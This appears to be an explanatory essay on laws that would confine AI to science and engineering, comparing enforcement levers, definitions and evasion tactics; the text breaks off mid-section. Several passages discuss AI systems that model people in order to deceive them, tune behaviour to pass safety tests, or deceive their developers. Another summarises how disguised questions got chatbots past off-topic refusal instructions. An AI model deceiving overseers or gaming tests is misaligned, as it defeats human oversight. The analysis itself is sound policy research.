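# Laws to restrict AI to technical domains: the enforcement levers compared

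## The idea of AI confined to science and engineering

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI that works only on science, mathematics and engineering. Such a system would not learn how people think, and it would not converse with them, advise them or keep them company. The researchers had in mind a design that a cautious developer might choose, but a government could also try to impose it through a *technical-domain mandate*, a binding rule that confines AI systems to those three fields. As far as public records show, no jurisdiction had such a mandate in force in early December 2026. Whether one could work depends largely on what a regulator could check independently, and on how easily a firm could escape the rule by renaming a product or keeping a forbidden system for its own use.

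### Some terms from machine learning

Current AI systems learn their tasks from data rather than following instructions that a programmer wrote. The physicist Anthony Aguirre outlines the process in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The core of such a system is a neural network, a mathematical structure made up of billions or trillions of numbers called *weights*. *Training* repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Inference* is running the trained network to get an answer. Developers often add *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, to change how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model again, so its purpose can change after release.

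The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

Aguirre also separates narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, from general-purpose AI, which can do many things that nobody trained it for. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. A model that learns to predict text has to pick up whatever abilities help in predicting it. Because people wrote the text, mostly for other people, those abilities include a fair amount of *human modeling*, which means representing and predicting what people think, want and do. This happens without developers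 adding it on purpose, and preventing it takes effort.

### STEM AI and the case against modeling people

Evan Hubinger described this idea as STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's inner workings, to make sure that the model does not reason about anything outside those fields.

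The safety argument is that an AI system needs information about people to deceive them. It must predict what they believe, what would change their minds and which checks they are likely to make, and it can learn this only from such information. A system without it might still have bad aims, but would be poorly equipped to pursue them by deception. Hubinger claims only that a model without human modeling could not trick people "to nearly the same extent" as one with a detailed picture of human behavior. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, similarly warns that an AI system with sufficiently detailed models of human cognition could perhaps manipulate the whole of society toward some goal.

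The argument does not apply to harms that require no deception. A model trained only on chemistry could still help someone make a poison.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had made the fuller case a year earlier, in a 2019 post called "Thoughts on Human Models". According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, their most important reason concerns testing. Machine-learning researchers hold back some data during training so that they can test a model on material it has not seen. Human approval can serve the same purpose. If a system knows nothing about people and they still approve of what it does, their approval is independent evidence that it works as intended. A system that models people may have shaped its behavior to win their approval, in which case the approval is very little evidence. *ARCHES* applies a version of this point to regulators. An independent testing body could use precise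 models of human beings to build simulated safety tests, but only while developers lack those models, because developers who have them can tune a system to pass the tests.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons are more speculative. They argue that if a powerful system that does not model people had a catastrophic bug, it would at worst pursue some unrelated goal and treat people as obstacles, though even that could cause extinction. A system that models people might, with such a bug, end up optimizing for human suffering. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious and able to suffer, and that a system that models people, who are agents with goals, is likely to develop an agent-like part of its own.

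Proponents also argue that a ban on modeling humans would be easier to inspect for than a limit on how models use it. Under a ban, an inspector would only have to check whether a model contains anything about people. If human modeling were permitted, the inspector would have to distinguish harmless reasoning about a user from reasoning about how to exploit that user, and the two may look much alike inside the model. The simpler check is still hard. Aguirre compares reading a network's weights to discerning thoughts by peering into a brain.

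Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that they found it hard to see how anyone would use a powerful system without human models to bring about a better future. Knowledge of people helps a system do what its users mean rather than only what they literally say, and it helps with any task that requires imitating human thought. A clean separation is also hard to achieve, since even the choice of a task carries some information about the people who chose it. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on systems without human models, because almost nobody was doing any, but they did not conclude that developers should give up human modeling altogether. They suggested favoring kinds of research that produce less of it by default, such as training in computer-generated simulations rather than on human text and images.

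Rohin Shah, commenting in the same newsletter, accepted the reasoning but rejected the program. He argued that people want very specific behavior from AI, that a system must take in a lot of information from them to provide it, and that a system that understands all that information in effect has a human model. He predicted that a system without one would not be very useful and that "people will use other techniques". The objection is strongest for open-ended requests and weakest for problems with a precise statement and a mechanical check, such as proving a theorem. STEM AI therefore looks most feasible where defining success requires the least human judgment.

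### Hubinger's assessment

Hubinger evaluated each of his eleven proposals on four criteria, two about alignment (whether a system does what people want) and two about competitiveness. He did not find STEM AI to be a safe design in itself.

*Outer alignment* is the question of whether people would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. Hubinger thought they probably would not in the case of STEM AI. In the limit, the best solver of technical problems would adopt subgoals that serve almost any aim, and those would set it at odds with humans. The proposal therefore rests on *inner alignment*, which concerns what training actually produces. The hope is that a model that never considers anything beyond its technical sandbox will never arrive at the dangerous behavior. But Hubinger noted that such a model could still build other models that do look beyond the sandbox. He thought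 this might be fixed by preventing the model from running any optimization of its own, or by ensuring that any objective it optimizes ignores later consequences. He expected either fix to be easier if the model does not model humans, but he left open which was right.

*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. In 2020 Hubinger could say only that this depended on how well machine learning would handle hard technical problems compared with other domains, and he pointed to early progress in theorem proving and protein folding.

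*Performance competitiveness* is a measure of whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. Confinement could severely limit its uses, though Hubinger noted that purely technical advances might cure major illnesses and bring larger economic gains than any other form of AI. But he also noted that STEM AI cannot help to align later systems, the use that safety researchers care about most. Its own safety comes from not reasoning about humans at all, and alignment is about humans. It was the only one of the eleven proposals with this defect. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without improving our understanding of how to make it safe.

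### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Two better-known proposals sound similar and would fare quite differently under a technical-domain mandate.

Aguirre defines *Tool AI* as AI that avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the web edition of his essay Keep The Future Human, he considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, such as an autonomous auction-bidding bot, a small but general language model, or the highly capable Go program AlphaGo. He would also allow a smart and general "oracle" if it only answers questions and leaves people to act. None of this rules out AI that deals with people. Aguirre wants AI assistants that owe their users a duty of loyalty, and he would handle impersonation and manipulation through separate laws. A technical-domain mandate would forbid those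 assistants, however weak or passive they were.

*Scientist AI* departs further from the idea, despite its name. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a system whose central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The Predictor models other agents' planning and deception to predict what they will do, but it is not supposed to be an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events.

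*The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the research organization behind the project, shows how much the design relies on knowledge of human behavior. Suppose a user enters the statement that a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the statement is true. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimate is 30 percent, the system withholds the figure. Estimating harm requires predicting what people would do with the answer, so human modeling is part of the safety mechanism.

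Bengio and his colleagues disagree with STEM AI about where the danger lies. They locate it in goals that a system acquires without anyone intending them, and they design the training so that the Predictor does not choose answers for their effects. If that works, knowledge of people does no harm in such a system, and STEM AI gives up that useful knowledge for little gain. If unintended goals can arise anyway, keeping the system ignorant of people is a second barrier. Nobody has settled which is the case. A legislature that banned human modeling outright would be taking a side, and it would outlaw one of the main designs researchers have proposed against deceptive AI.

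### What confinement would cost

Hubinger's question about training now has a partial answer, and it does not favor STEM AI. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

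Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing a close relative, the determinant (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic credited its proof to an internal research version of Claude. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张 2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that the model also wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

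These problems are about as purely technical as any, and the systems that solved them came from a line of models that also chat, advise and write for human readers. A confined system might also have solved them, and narrow systems have had other successes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. But as Aguirre notes, general-purpose models get much of their generality from the people who give them feedback during training. A developer who excludes human writing and feedback has to find another source for the reasoning skill that comes with them, which is hard to do.

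The loss outside research is clearer. People use general-purpose models as tutors, translators, writing aids and sources of medical and legal advice, and a strict mandate would end these uses. Aguirre admits that even his milder limits would delay cures for disease, and he calls the delay "a real cost". But he argues that medical advances would be worth little if AI brought on a global conflict or the collapse of society. That argument supports accepting some delay, but it is weaker support for confining AI to technical work in particular, since a mandate would also remove weak and passive systems that he considers manageable.

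### From voluntary restraint to a mandate

A developer could adopt STEM AI without any law requiring it, but it alone would lose customers and perhaps slow its research, while everyone, including its competitors, would benefit from having fewer manipulative systems in the world. Those competitors would carry on as before. Shah's remark that people will use other techniques amounts to the same forecast. Aguirre describes companies racing for a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, and governments that fear falling behind their rivals. A binding rule would reduce this disadvantage, at least within one country, because it would put the same limit on every firm there. Aguirre proposes legal measures for similar reasons, though his center on computing power and liability.

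A government has five main *levers*, or points at which it could enforce such a rule. A product ban forbids firms to offer certain kinds of system, such as companion chatbots. A licensing rule requires official permission for any *human-facing deployment*, which means making an AI system available to talk with people, advise them, persuade them or keep them company. A data rule limits what developers may use in training, so that a model learns less about people. A computing-power rule sets conditions on the large amounts of computation that advanced models need. A purchasing rule restricts what public agencies may buy, but not what private customers may buy.

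## How a law could define a technical system

Each of these levers needs a definition of the systems it would exempt. A legislature can base that definition on what firms do with a system or on the system itself, and the choice affects whether the law serves the purpose that Hubinger and others had in mind.

### Rules about use and rules about the model

A *use-side rule* governs what a system is offered or used for, regardless of its capabilities, while a *model-side rule* governs what a system contains or can do, however people use it.

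Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model only to chemists, under a contract that forbids any use outside the laboratory, and the chemists comply. The company has fully satisfied a use-side mandate. But the model learned from human writing and can still predict what readers, including the chemists, will believe, which is the ability STEM AI was supposed to lack.

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A program that ranks job applicants falls under strict rules because of its use, even if its design is simple. Duties apply to a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

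Some legal scholars and computer scientists think regulators should mostly aim rules at AI's uses and effects, and use technical proxies sparingly. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They point out that one model can screen tenants, write children's stories and help programmers. The risks are discrimination in the first use, unsuitable material in the second and insecure code in the third. What the uses share is technical properties, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm.

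That argument is persuasive for harms that belong to a particular use. A legislature worried mainly about children befriending chatbots could write only a use-side rule. The argument is less persuasive for the danger that STEM AI addresses, because a model that can deceive people keeps that ability in every use. A legislature trying to reduce that danger needs a model-side rule, even if the available ones are crude.

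### Four definitions and the evidence for each

A law could define a technical system by its stated purpose, by its type of output, by what it can do, or by what its developers trained it on.

Under a stated-purpose definition, a system is technical if its provider offers it only for work in the three permitted fields. This is a use-side rule, and documents would settle most disputes. The AI Act already relies on a similar concept, the "intended purpose", which regulators determine from a provider's instructions for use, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as intended if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples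 or product positioning promote them. A buyer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

Investigators enforcing a technical-domain mandate could work the same way, comparing the firm's contract with its advertisements. They would learn whether the firm's claims are consistent, which is worth knowing, but very little about the model.

EU regulators have already used the word "technical" in an exemption based on how AI is used. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026 on the duty to mark AI-generated content. The duty may not apply to industrial applications that are strictly technical, that only a limited number of professionals are meant to see, and whose output stays inside the company. These conditions concern the work and its audience, so a factory could meet them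 with a model that can also do non-technical work.

A law could define technical systems by their output and allow those that produce only certain things, such as atomic coordinates, weather maps or formal proofs, and never ordinary language. An inspector could settle most disputes by running the system and reading its technical specification. But a firm could put a filter around a chat model so that only coordinates or code came out, so the law would have to apply to the model behind the filter, and the inspector would need access to it. Code is also hard to classify because a program can contain comments and messages in plain English.

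Defining a technical system by what it is unable to do comes closest to the safety aim. The system would count as technical only if it could not competently converse, persuade, predict people's behavior or do other work outside the permitted fields. Tests can prove that a model has such an ability but not that it lacks one, because failed attempts may only mean that the testers never found the right prompt or that the model needs a little fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a system built for one task know what to measure, can limit the range of inputs, and can repeat one another's results, but lose all three advantages with a general-purpose model. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, as it does in New York legislation with an *inability test*, which exempts a system only if it cannot respond outside its stated purpose.

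The last option is to count a system as technical if its developers trained it only on technical material. The evidence would be the datasets, the logs of the training run, and a record of any earlier model whose weights the developers started from. Complete records could settle a dispute. Without them, an inspector would struggle to check the developers' claim, because the finished weights do not include a list of the training data. The law would also have to define technical material. A physics paper contains equations, but it also contains prose meant to persuade rival researchers. If a developer has a chatbot write practice problems for a mathematics model, somebody must decide whether those problems count as technical data or as the chatbot's writing.

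Legislators can combine these definitions. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of the largest models, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model must meet all three conditions. If a law restricted only models that fit this definition, a firm could escape it by failing one condition, perhaps by arguing that its data set was not broad. A stricter law would permit only models that are narrow in all three respects: data, output and ability.

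The same law requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to related definitions such as that of a "frontier model", to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Under a definition based on ability, developers can't be sure before training whether they will be covered, since nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A definition based on stated purpose lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify the purpose, at least where the firm's documents are private.

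### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn a definition based on ability into one that firms can apply. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider places it on the market. A company that sold such a model only to chemists would therefore still be selling a general-purpose model. The definition excludes models still in research or development before release.

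The Commission acknowledged that this wording gives firms no specific criteria. It thought that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible, and it wanted conditions that were simple to check. It settled on what it calls an indicative criterion, with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if

- its *training compute*, the total arithmetic used to train it, exceeds 10²³ FLOP, and
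- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The number comes from the Act's preamble, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights. The Commission preferred training compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure. For many language models the approximate formula is

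C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the line. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it over. If the Commission had used a limit of a billion parameters, the two models would have changed places.

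The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may consider benchmark scores in future. It had already raised the threshold tenfold. The consultation version proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts. The Commission explains that several of the smaller models it had first used as examples came from academic groups and nonprofits, which trained them only for research. It did not think such models were representative of those the Act should cover. The reasons for the increase therefore had little to do with what models at either level can do. The higher threshold is still a hundredth or less of the compute used to train the leading models of early 2025. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, cites a count by the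 research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models at that level, with another 126 possibly above it.

The second part of the criterion covers models that generate language because, in the Commission's view, no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators are usually narrower, but the Commission considered them flexible enough to include. In a footnote, the Commission counts code as "text", so a model that writes only computer programs meets this part of the criterion.

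Exceptions run both ways. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has that generality and range. The guidelines illustrate this mostly with imaginary models that each used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
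|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of internet writing | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Composes songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if that is all it does well |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No, if that is all it does well |

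The definitions depend mostly on the phrase that repeats in the last column. The number settles the easy cases, but in the hard ones the regulator still has to determine what the model can do, and it is difficult to prove that the model cannot do more.

A technical-domain mandate could not simply borrow the Commission's test, which separates general models from narrow ones. The mandate has to separate technical systems from those that deal with people, and a narrow system can do the latter. A speech generator that only reads text aloud is narrow, and so is a companion chatbot that is good only at affectionate small talk. The Commission's own list includes a language model trained with 10²² FLOP that falls outside the general-purpose rules because it cannot handle a wide range of tasks, but the example does not rule out a model that is charming to talk to.

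Misclassifying a system would also have more serious consequences under a mandate. The EU's AI Act gives providers of most general-purpose models duties such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A firm whose model is wrongly classed as general-purpose has extra paperwork, and since August 2026 it can be fined for neglecting it. Under a mandate, the same error could take a harmless transcription program off the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

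### Six test cases

The table below applies the four definitions to six kinds of system. "Passes" means the system counts as technical and a mandate would allow it. The results are for typical designs, and an unusual product could be classified differently.

| System | Stated purpose | Type of output | Ability | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
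| Formal theorem prover | Passes | Passes only if the law accepts code | Depends on how the developer built it | Depends on how the developer built it |
| Coding assistant | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Medical diagnosis system | Unclear | Passes if it returns only a finding or a probability | Passes if it can only read scans or test results | Depends on whether it learned from doctors' notes |
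| Mathematics tutor | Passes by subject, fails by activity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| General chatbot told to refuse non-technical questions | Passes if every document states the limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the protein-structure model passes every test. It takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms, and it is so similar to the Commission's weather example that its training compute hardly matters.

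A theorem prover may be less safe than it looks, depending on how it was trained. One developer might train a prover from nothing on formal statements and proofs, while another might fine-tune a chat model to write proofs in Lean. The two products could have the same customers and print the same proofs, so neither stated purpose nor output would distinguish them. Lean is also a programming language, so both presumably generate "text" in the Commission's sense. But the second prover probably retains a great deal of information about people from its earlier training. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after developers fine-tune it for one task. The European Commission reaches a similar result by treating everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. A different company that fine-tunes the model normally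 becomes the provider of the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The choice of definition would matter to mathematicians. The Lean proofs of November 2026 came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's general-purpose lines, so a definition by ability or training data would probably exclude the most successful provers available.

Coding assistants are the hardest case for a legislature. Programming is ordinarily considered engineering, but the typical assistant fails three of the definitions because it explains its work in English, was trained on comments and discussions as well as code, and has to infer what a programmer wants from a vague request. An exemption for coding tools would allow models with much the same knowledge of people as a chatbot, but without one, the mandate would ban much of what engineers now use AI for.

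In medical diagnosis, a program that finds tumors in scans models bodies and does almost no human modeling, while one that interviews patients and reads their doctors' notes does a lot. A data rule that banned all information about people would exclude both programs, but one that banned only information about thought and behavior could allow the tumor finder. A definition by stated purpose would not settle either case unless the law said whether treating patients counts as science. Existing law can also place strict requirements on AI components that are very narrow. As Mayer Brown notes, the AI Act applies its full set of high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

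Whether a law permits an AI mathematics tutor depends on whether it lists subjects or activities. A statute that permits "systems for mathematics" allows the tutor, but one that permits only systems for proving and calculating does not, because the tutor's job is teaching. A good tutor models people by design, since it works out what a pupil has misunderstood and what explanation will change the pupil's mind. Drafters who care about the safety aim should therefore list permitted activities rather than subjects.

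The easiest way for a developer to comply with a stated-purpose definition is to instruct a chatbot to refuse off-topic requests, which can be done in an afternoon. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. It gave each of 20 downloadable language models 21 different jobs, with written instructions on what to answer and what to refuse, and then asked factual questions unrelated to the job. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12 percent of these questions. When another model had rewritten the questions to look relevant, the failure rate rose to about 71 percent. The large Qwen-3 model refused 99 percent of the undisguised English questions but only 29 percent of the disguised ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76 percent of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate requests.

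The figures are a rough guide to what a current chatbot with a technical brief would do, because the models were from 2025 and their jobs were not confined to science. Reminding the models of their instructions also helped considerably. But a chatbot that refused every off-topic question would still fail the three model-side definitions, because it would keep all its knowledge about people and use some of it to recognize which questions to refuse. The European Commission takes a comparable position on its strictest category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belong in this category. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than that number suggests, but it cannot remove the model from the category by citing added safeguards.

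## What regulators can see, and how firms avoid a rule

A definition determines what a law forbids, but a firm tempted to break the law will also consider what the regulator can prove. Violations are hardest to prove under the definitions closest to the safety aim, where compliance is hardest to check.

An *observable* is a fact that a regulator can check without relying only on the firm's word. Four questions help to judge how much a lever gives a regulator to work with:

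1. What fact does the rule turn on?
2. Who holds the evidence of that fact?
3. Can anyone check it independently of the firm?
4. Does the check come before the harm or after it?

A rule that no app may present itself as the user's friend governs how the app behaves in conversation. Every customer has the evidence, and an inspector with a phone can check it in an afternoon, though only after release, when some users will already have become attached to the app. A rule that no developer may train a model on private letters governs what goes into a dataset. The evidence is on the developer's own servers, so an inspector needs either cooperation or a legal power to demand the files, but could demand them before the product goes on sale, or even before training starts.

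Other companies often hold some of the non-public evidence about a developer. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing the developer used, and a payment processor knows how much money came in. A dishonest developer would have to persuade those companies to lie as well. Records that a firm needs for its own business are also more trustworthy than records it writes only for an inspector, because the firm loses money if its business records are wrong.

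The timing of enforcement matters most where nobody can undo the harm. A regulator can order a companion chatbot off the market and fine the seller, but cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a system inside a laboratory deceived its developers and did something catastrophic, a penalty afterward would do very little good.

Wang and colleagues argue that model size and training compute are easy to check but are the wrong facts to base a rule on. Legislatures often have to choose between the fact they care about and one they can check.

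### When compliance pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968) is the standard account of how detection and punishment work together. It treats the decision to break a law like other economic choices. In the model, the public mainly controls the size of the punishment and the probability of discovering and convicting an offender, which depends on spending on police and courts.

For a firm that weighs only money, and cares only about the average result, the model reduces to a simple condition. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, F the penalty, and p the probability that the regulator detects the violation and makes the penalty stick. A firm that breaks the rule gains G and expects to lose p × F, so it complies when

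p × F > G

The probability is the chance that someone notices the violation, collects evidence and wins the case. If any of these steps fails, the firm doesn't pay.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a mandate sets a penalty of $100 million per violation. One firm is considering selling a forbidden companion chatbot to the public, and another is considering using a forbidden model internally to plan sales and negotiations.

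| Invented figures | Chatbot on public sale | Model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule (G) | $50 million | $200 million |
| Probability of a penalty (p) | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Penalty (F) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | $90 million | $5 million |
| What the firm does | Complies | Breaks the rule |

The second firm is hard to deter. Better inspection alone would not be enough, because even if the firm were certain to be caught, it would pay only $100 million, half of what it gains. If the regulator raised only the fine, it would have to exceed $4 billion. Raising the probability of detection to 50 percent, perhaps by using several levers at once to monitor the firm, would reduce the necessary fine to just over $400 million.

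Writing the $4 billion fine into the statute is an imperfect substitute for improving detection, although it avoids the cost of more inspectors. A firm cannot pay more than it has, and a court may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a violation that harmed nobody. A company that expects ruin if an inspector finds its system also has more reason to hide it well.

A regulator also weakens deterrence when it mistakenly penalizes firms that obey the rule. If a firm that complies still has a probability q of being penalized, complying saves it only (p − q) × F. Suppose the definition of a technical system is so vague that compliant firms face a 50 percent chance of a penalty. The seller of the chatbot then saves only $40 million by complying, which is less than the $50 million it would gain from breaking the rule.

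The condition leaves out reputation and personal liability. Firms care about their reputation with customers, investors and the engineers they want to hire, and a scandal may cost more than the fine. But a firm suffers that loss only if people find out, so reputation protects the public much better against the chatbot than against the in-house model. Shareholders ultimately bear a company's fine, but an executive who is personally liable and risks a ban or a prison sentence may refuse to approve a profitable project.

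Many people also obey laws because they think they should. Becker allowed for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the other influences on the decision to break the law. This sense of duty may matter a lot in an AI company, because a forbidden project would need many employees, some of whom might refuse or report it. Unlike concern for reputation, it works even when detection is unlikely. But a legislature would be unwise to depend on it, because it is weakest in the firms that most need restraining.

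### Three ways around a rule

Firms avoid rules in three main ways. *Relabeling* means changing a product's description or stated purpose, but not what it does, so that it falls outside a rule. *Threshold redesign* means changing the product just enough to put it on the permitted side of a numerical limit. *Concealment* means keeping a forbidden activity where the regulator is unlikely to find it, often mixed in with a permitted one. For AI, the most worrying kind of concealment is *quiet internal use*, in which a firm runs a restricted system itself without offering it to anyone else.

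These tactics call for different remedies. The regulator can still see a renamed product but now has to prove what it is for. If calling the companion chatbot a mathematics coach cut the probability of a penalty from 90 percent to 40 percent, the expected penalty would fall to $40 million, and selling the chatbot would become profitable. Threshold redesign is usually legal. When it is, the probability of a penalty is zero, so a larger fine would have no effect and the remedy is a better rule. Concealment makes a violation less likely to be noticed, so the remedy is more evidence.

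Regulators outside AI have met all three, with mixed success.

### Research chemicals sold for human use

American law classifies a substance as a drug largely by how its seller intends people to use it. Laboratories buy many of the same substances for experiments, and those sold only for that purpose do not need approval as medicines. This exemption resembles defining a technical AI system by its stated purpose.

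In December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to several online sellers of semaglutide (the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy) and similar compounds. The sellers had labeled their products "for research use only" or as unfit for human consumption, but their websites promoted effects such as weight loss. The FDA concluded from the websites that the sellers intended people to take the products. EU regulators establish an AI system's intended purpose in much the same way.

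The method catches careless sellers, but a more careful one could delete every mention of weight loss and leave the FDA with only circumstantial evidence, such as a vial that holds a convenient human dose. A warning letter imposes no fine, although ignoring it may lead to seizure or a court order. Similar products were still on sale online a year after the letters.

The FDA faced a harder version of the problem with laboratory test kits. A manufacturer can sell a kit for research without the review that a diagnostic test needs, but some laboratories use such kits on patients. In draft guidance in 2011, the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling to laboratories they knew were doing this. In the final guidance, in 2013, it dropped the proposal and said it would consider all the circumstances of a sale. Under a technical-domain mandate, a developer might honestly sell a model as a research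 instrument to a company that turns it into a companion app. The statute would have to specify whether the developer is responsible for uses it knows about.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules offer unusually precise evidence of how firms redesign products around a threshold, because officials could measure everything that mattered. The rules set a target in kilometers per liter that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. The maker of a car just below a step could get an easier target by adding a few kilograms, but adding more brought no further advantage until the next step.

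*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined the weights of all new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. More than twice as many models were at each step as at the weights around it. If makers had ignored the steps, the distribution of weights would have been fairly smooth. The excess was confined to the 10-kilogram band at each step, so makers could evidently control weight very precisely.

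To measure the effect, Ito and Sallee estimated what the curve would have looked like without the steps and compared it with the actual one. They concluded that the rule led makers to add an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of models. The data did not include sales, so this is a share of models rather than of cars sold. The extra weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel, and heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the cost to society at roughly $1 billion a year, which they describe as a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

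In 2009 the government introduced new standards, with most weight steps about 120 kilograms wide instead of 250, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, since buyers' tastes are very unlikely to have shifted to exactly the new weights in the same period. It also suggests that redrawing a threshold does little to stop firms from designing products around it.

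Better inspection would not have helped either, because any inspector can weigh a car and the makers were not lying about the weight. The problem was that the rule rewarded weight, which firms could change cheaply and the government did not want more of. Ito and Sallee call this kind of rule attribute-based regulation, because what it requires depends on a secondary attribute that is not its target.

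They find that such rules can have a benefit. A single target for every car may impose much higher costs on makers of large cars than on makers of small ones, and a target that varies with weight evens out some of the difference. But in their simulations, a single target worked better than a weight-based one if firms that beat it could sell their surplus credits to firms that missed it. The United States uses a target that changes gradually with the area between a car's wheels. This removes the steps at which products cluster, but makers still gain a little from every increase in size.

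A numerical limit in an AI law would also tempt developers to stay just below it if they could do so without changing what worries the legislature. Chipmakers have already redesigned processors to meet export limits. A developer could likewise stop training just below 10²³ FLOP, the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, and sell a companion chatbot that is just as persuasive. Duties that increase gradually with the number would reduce clustering just below the limit. They would be less useful in a law that simply permits or forbids a system, because such a law has to draw a line somewhere.

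### Proprietary trading and the Volcker rule

Under the Volcker rule, part of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whether a bank may make a trade depends on its motive. The rule bans proprietary trading, in which a bank uses its own money to profit from short-term price changes. It permits market-making, in which a bank holds securities so that its customers can buy or sell whenever they want. Both activities involve buying a bond and selling it later, preferably at a higher price. *Regulating Motivation*, an article in the Texas Law Review, opens with a complaint by Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, that establishing a trader's intent would require "a lawyer and a psychiatrist sitting next to you".

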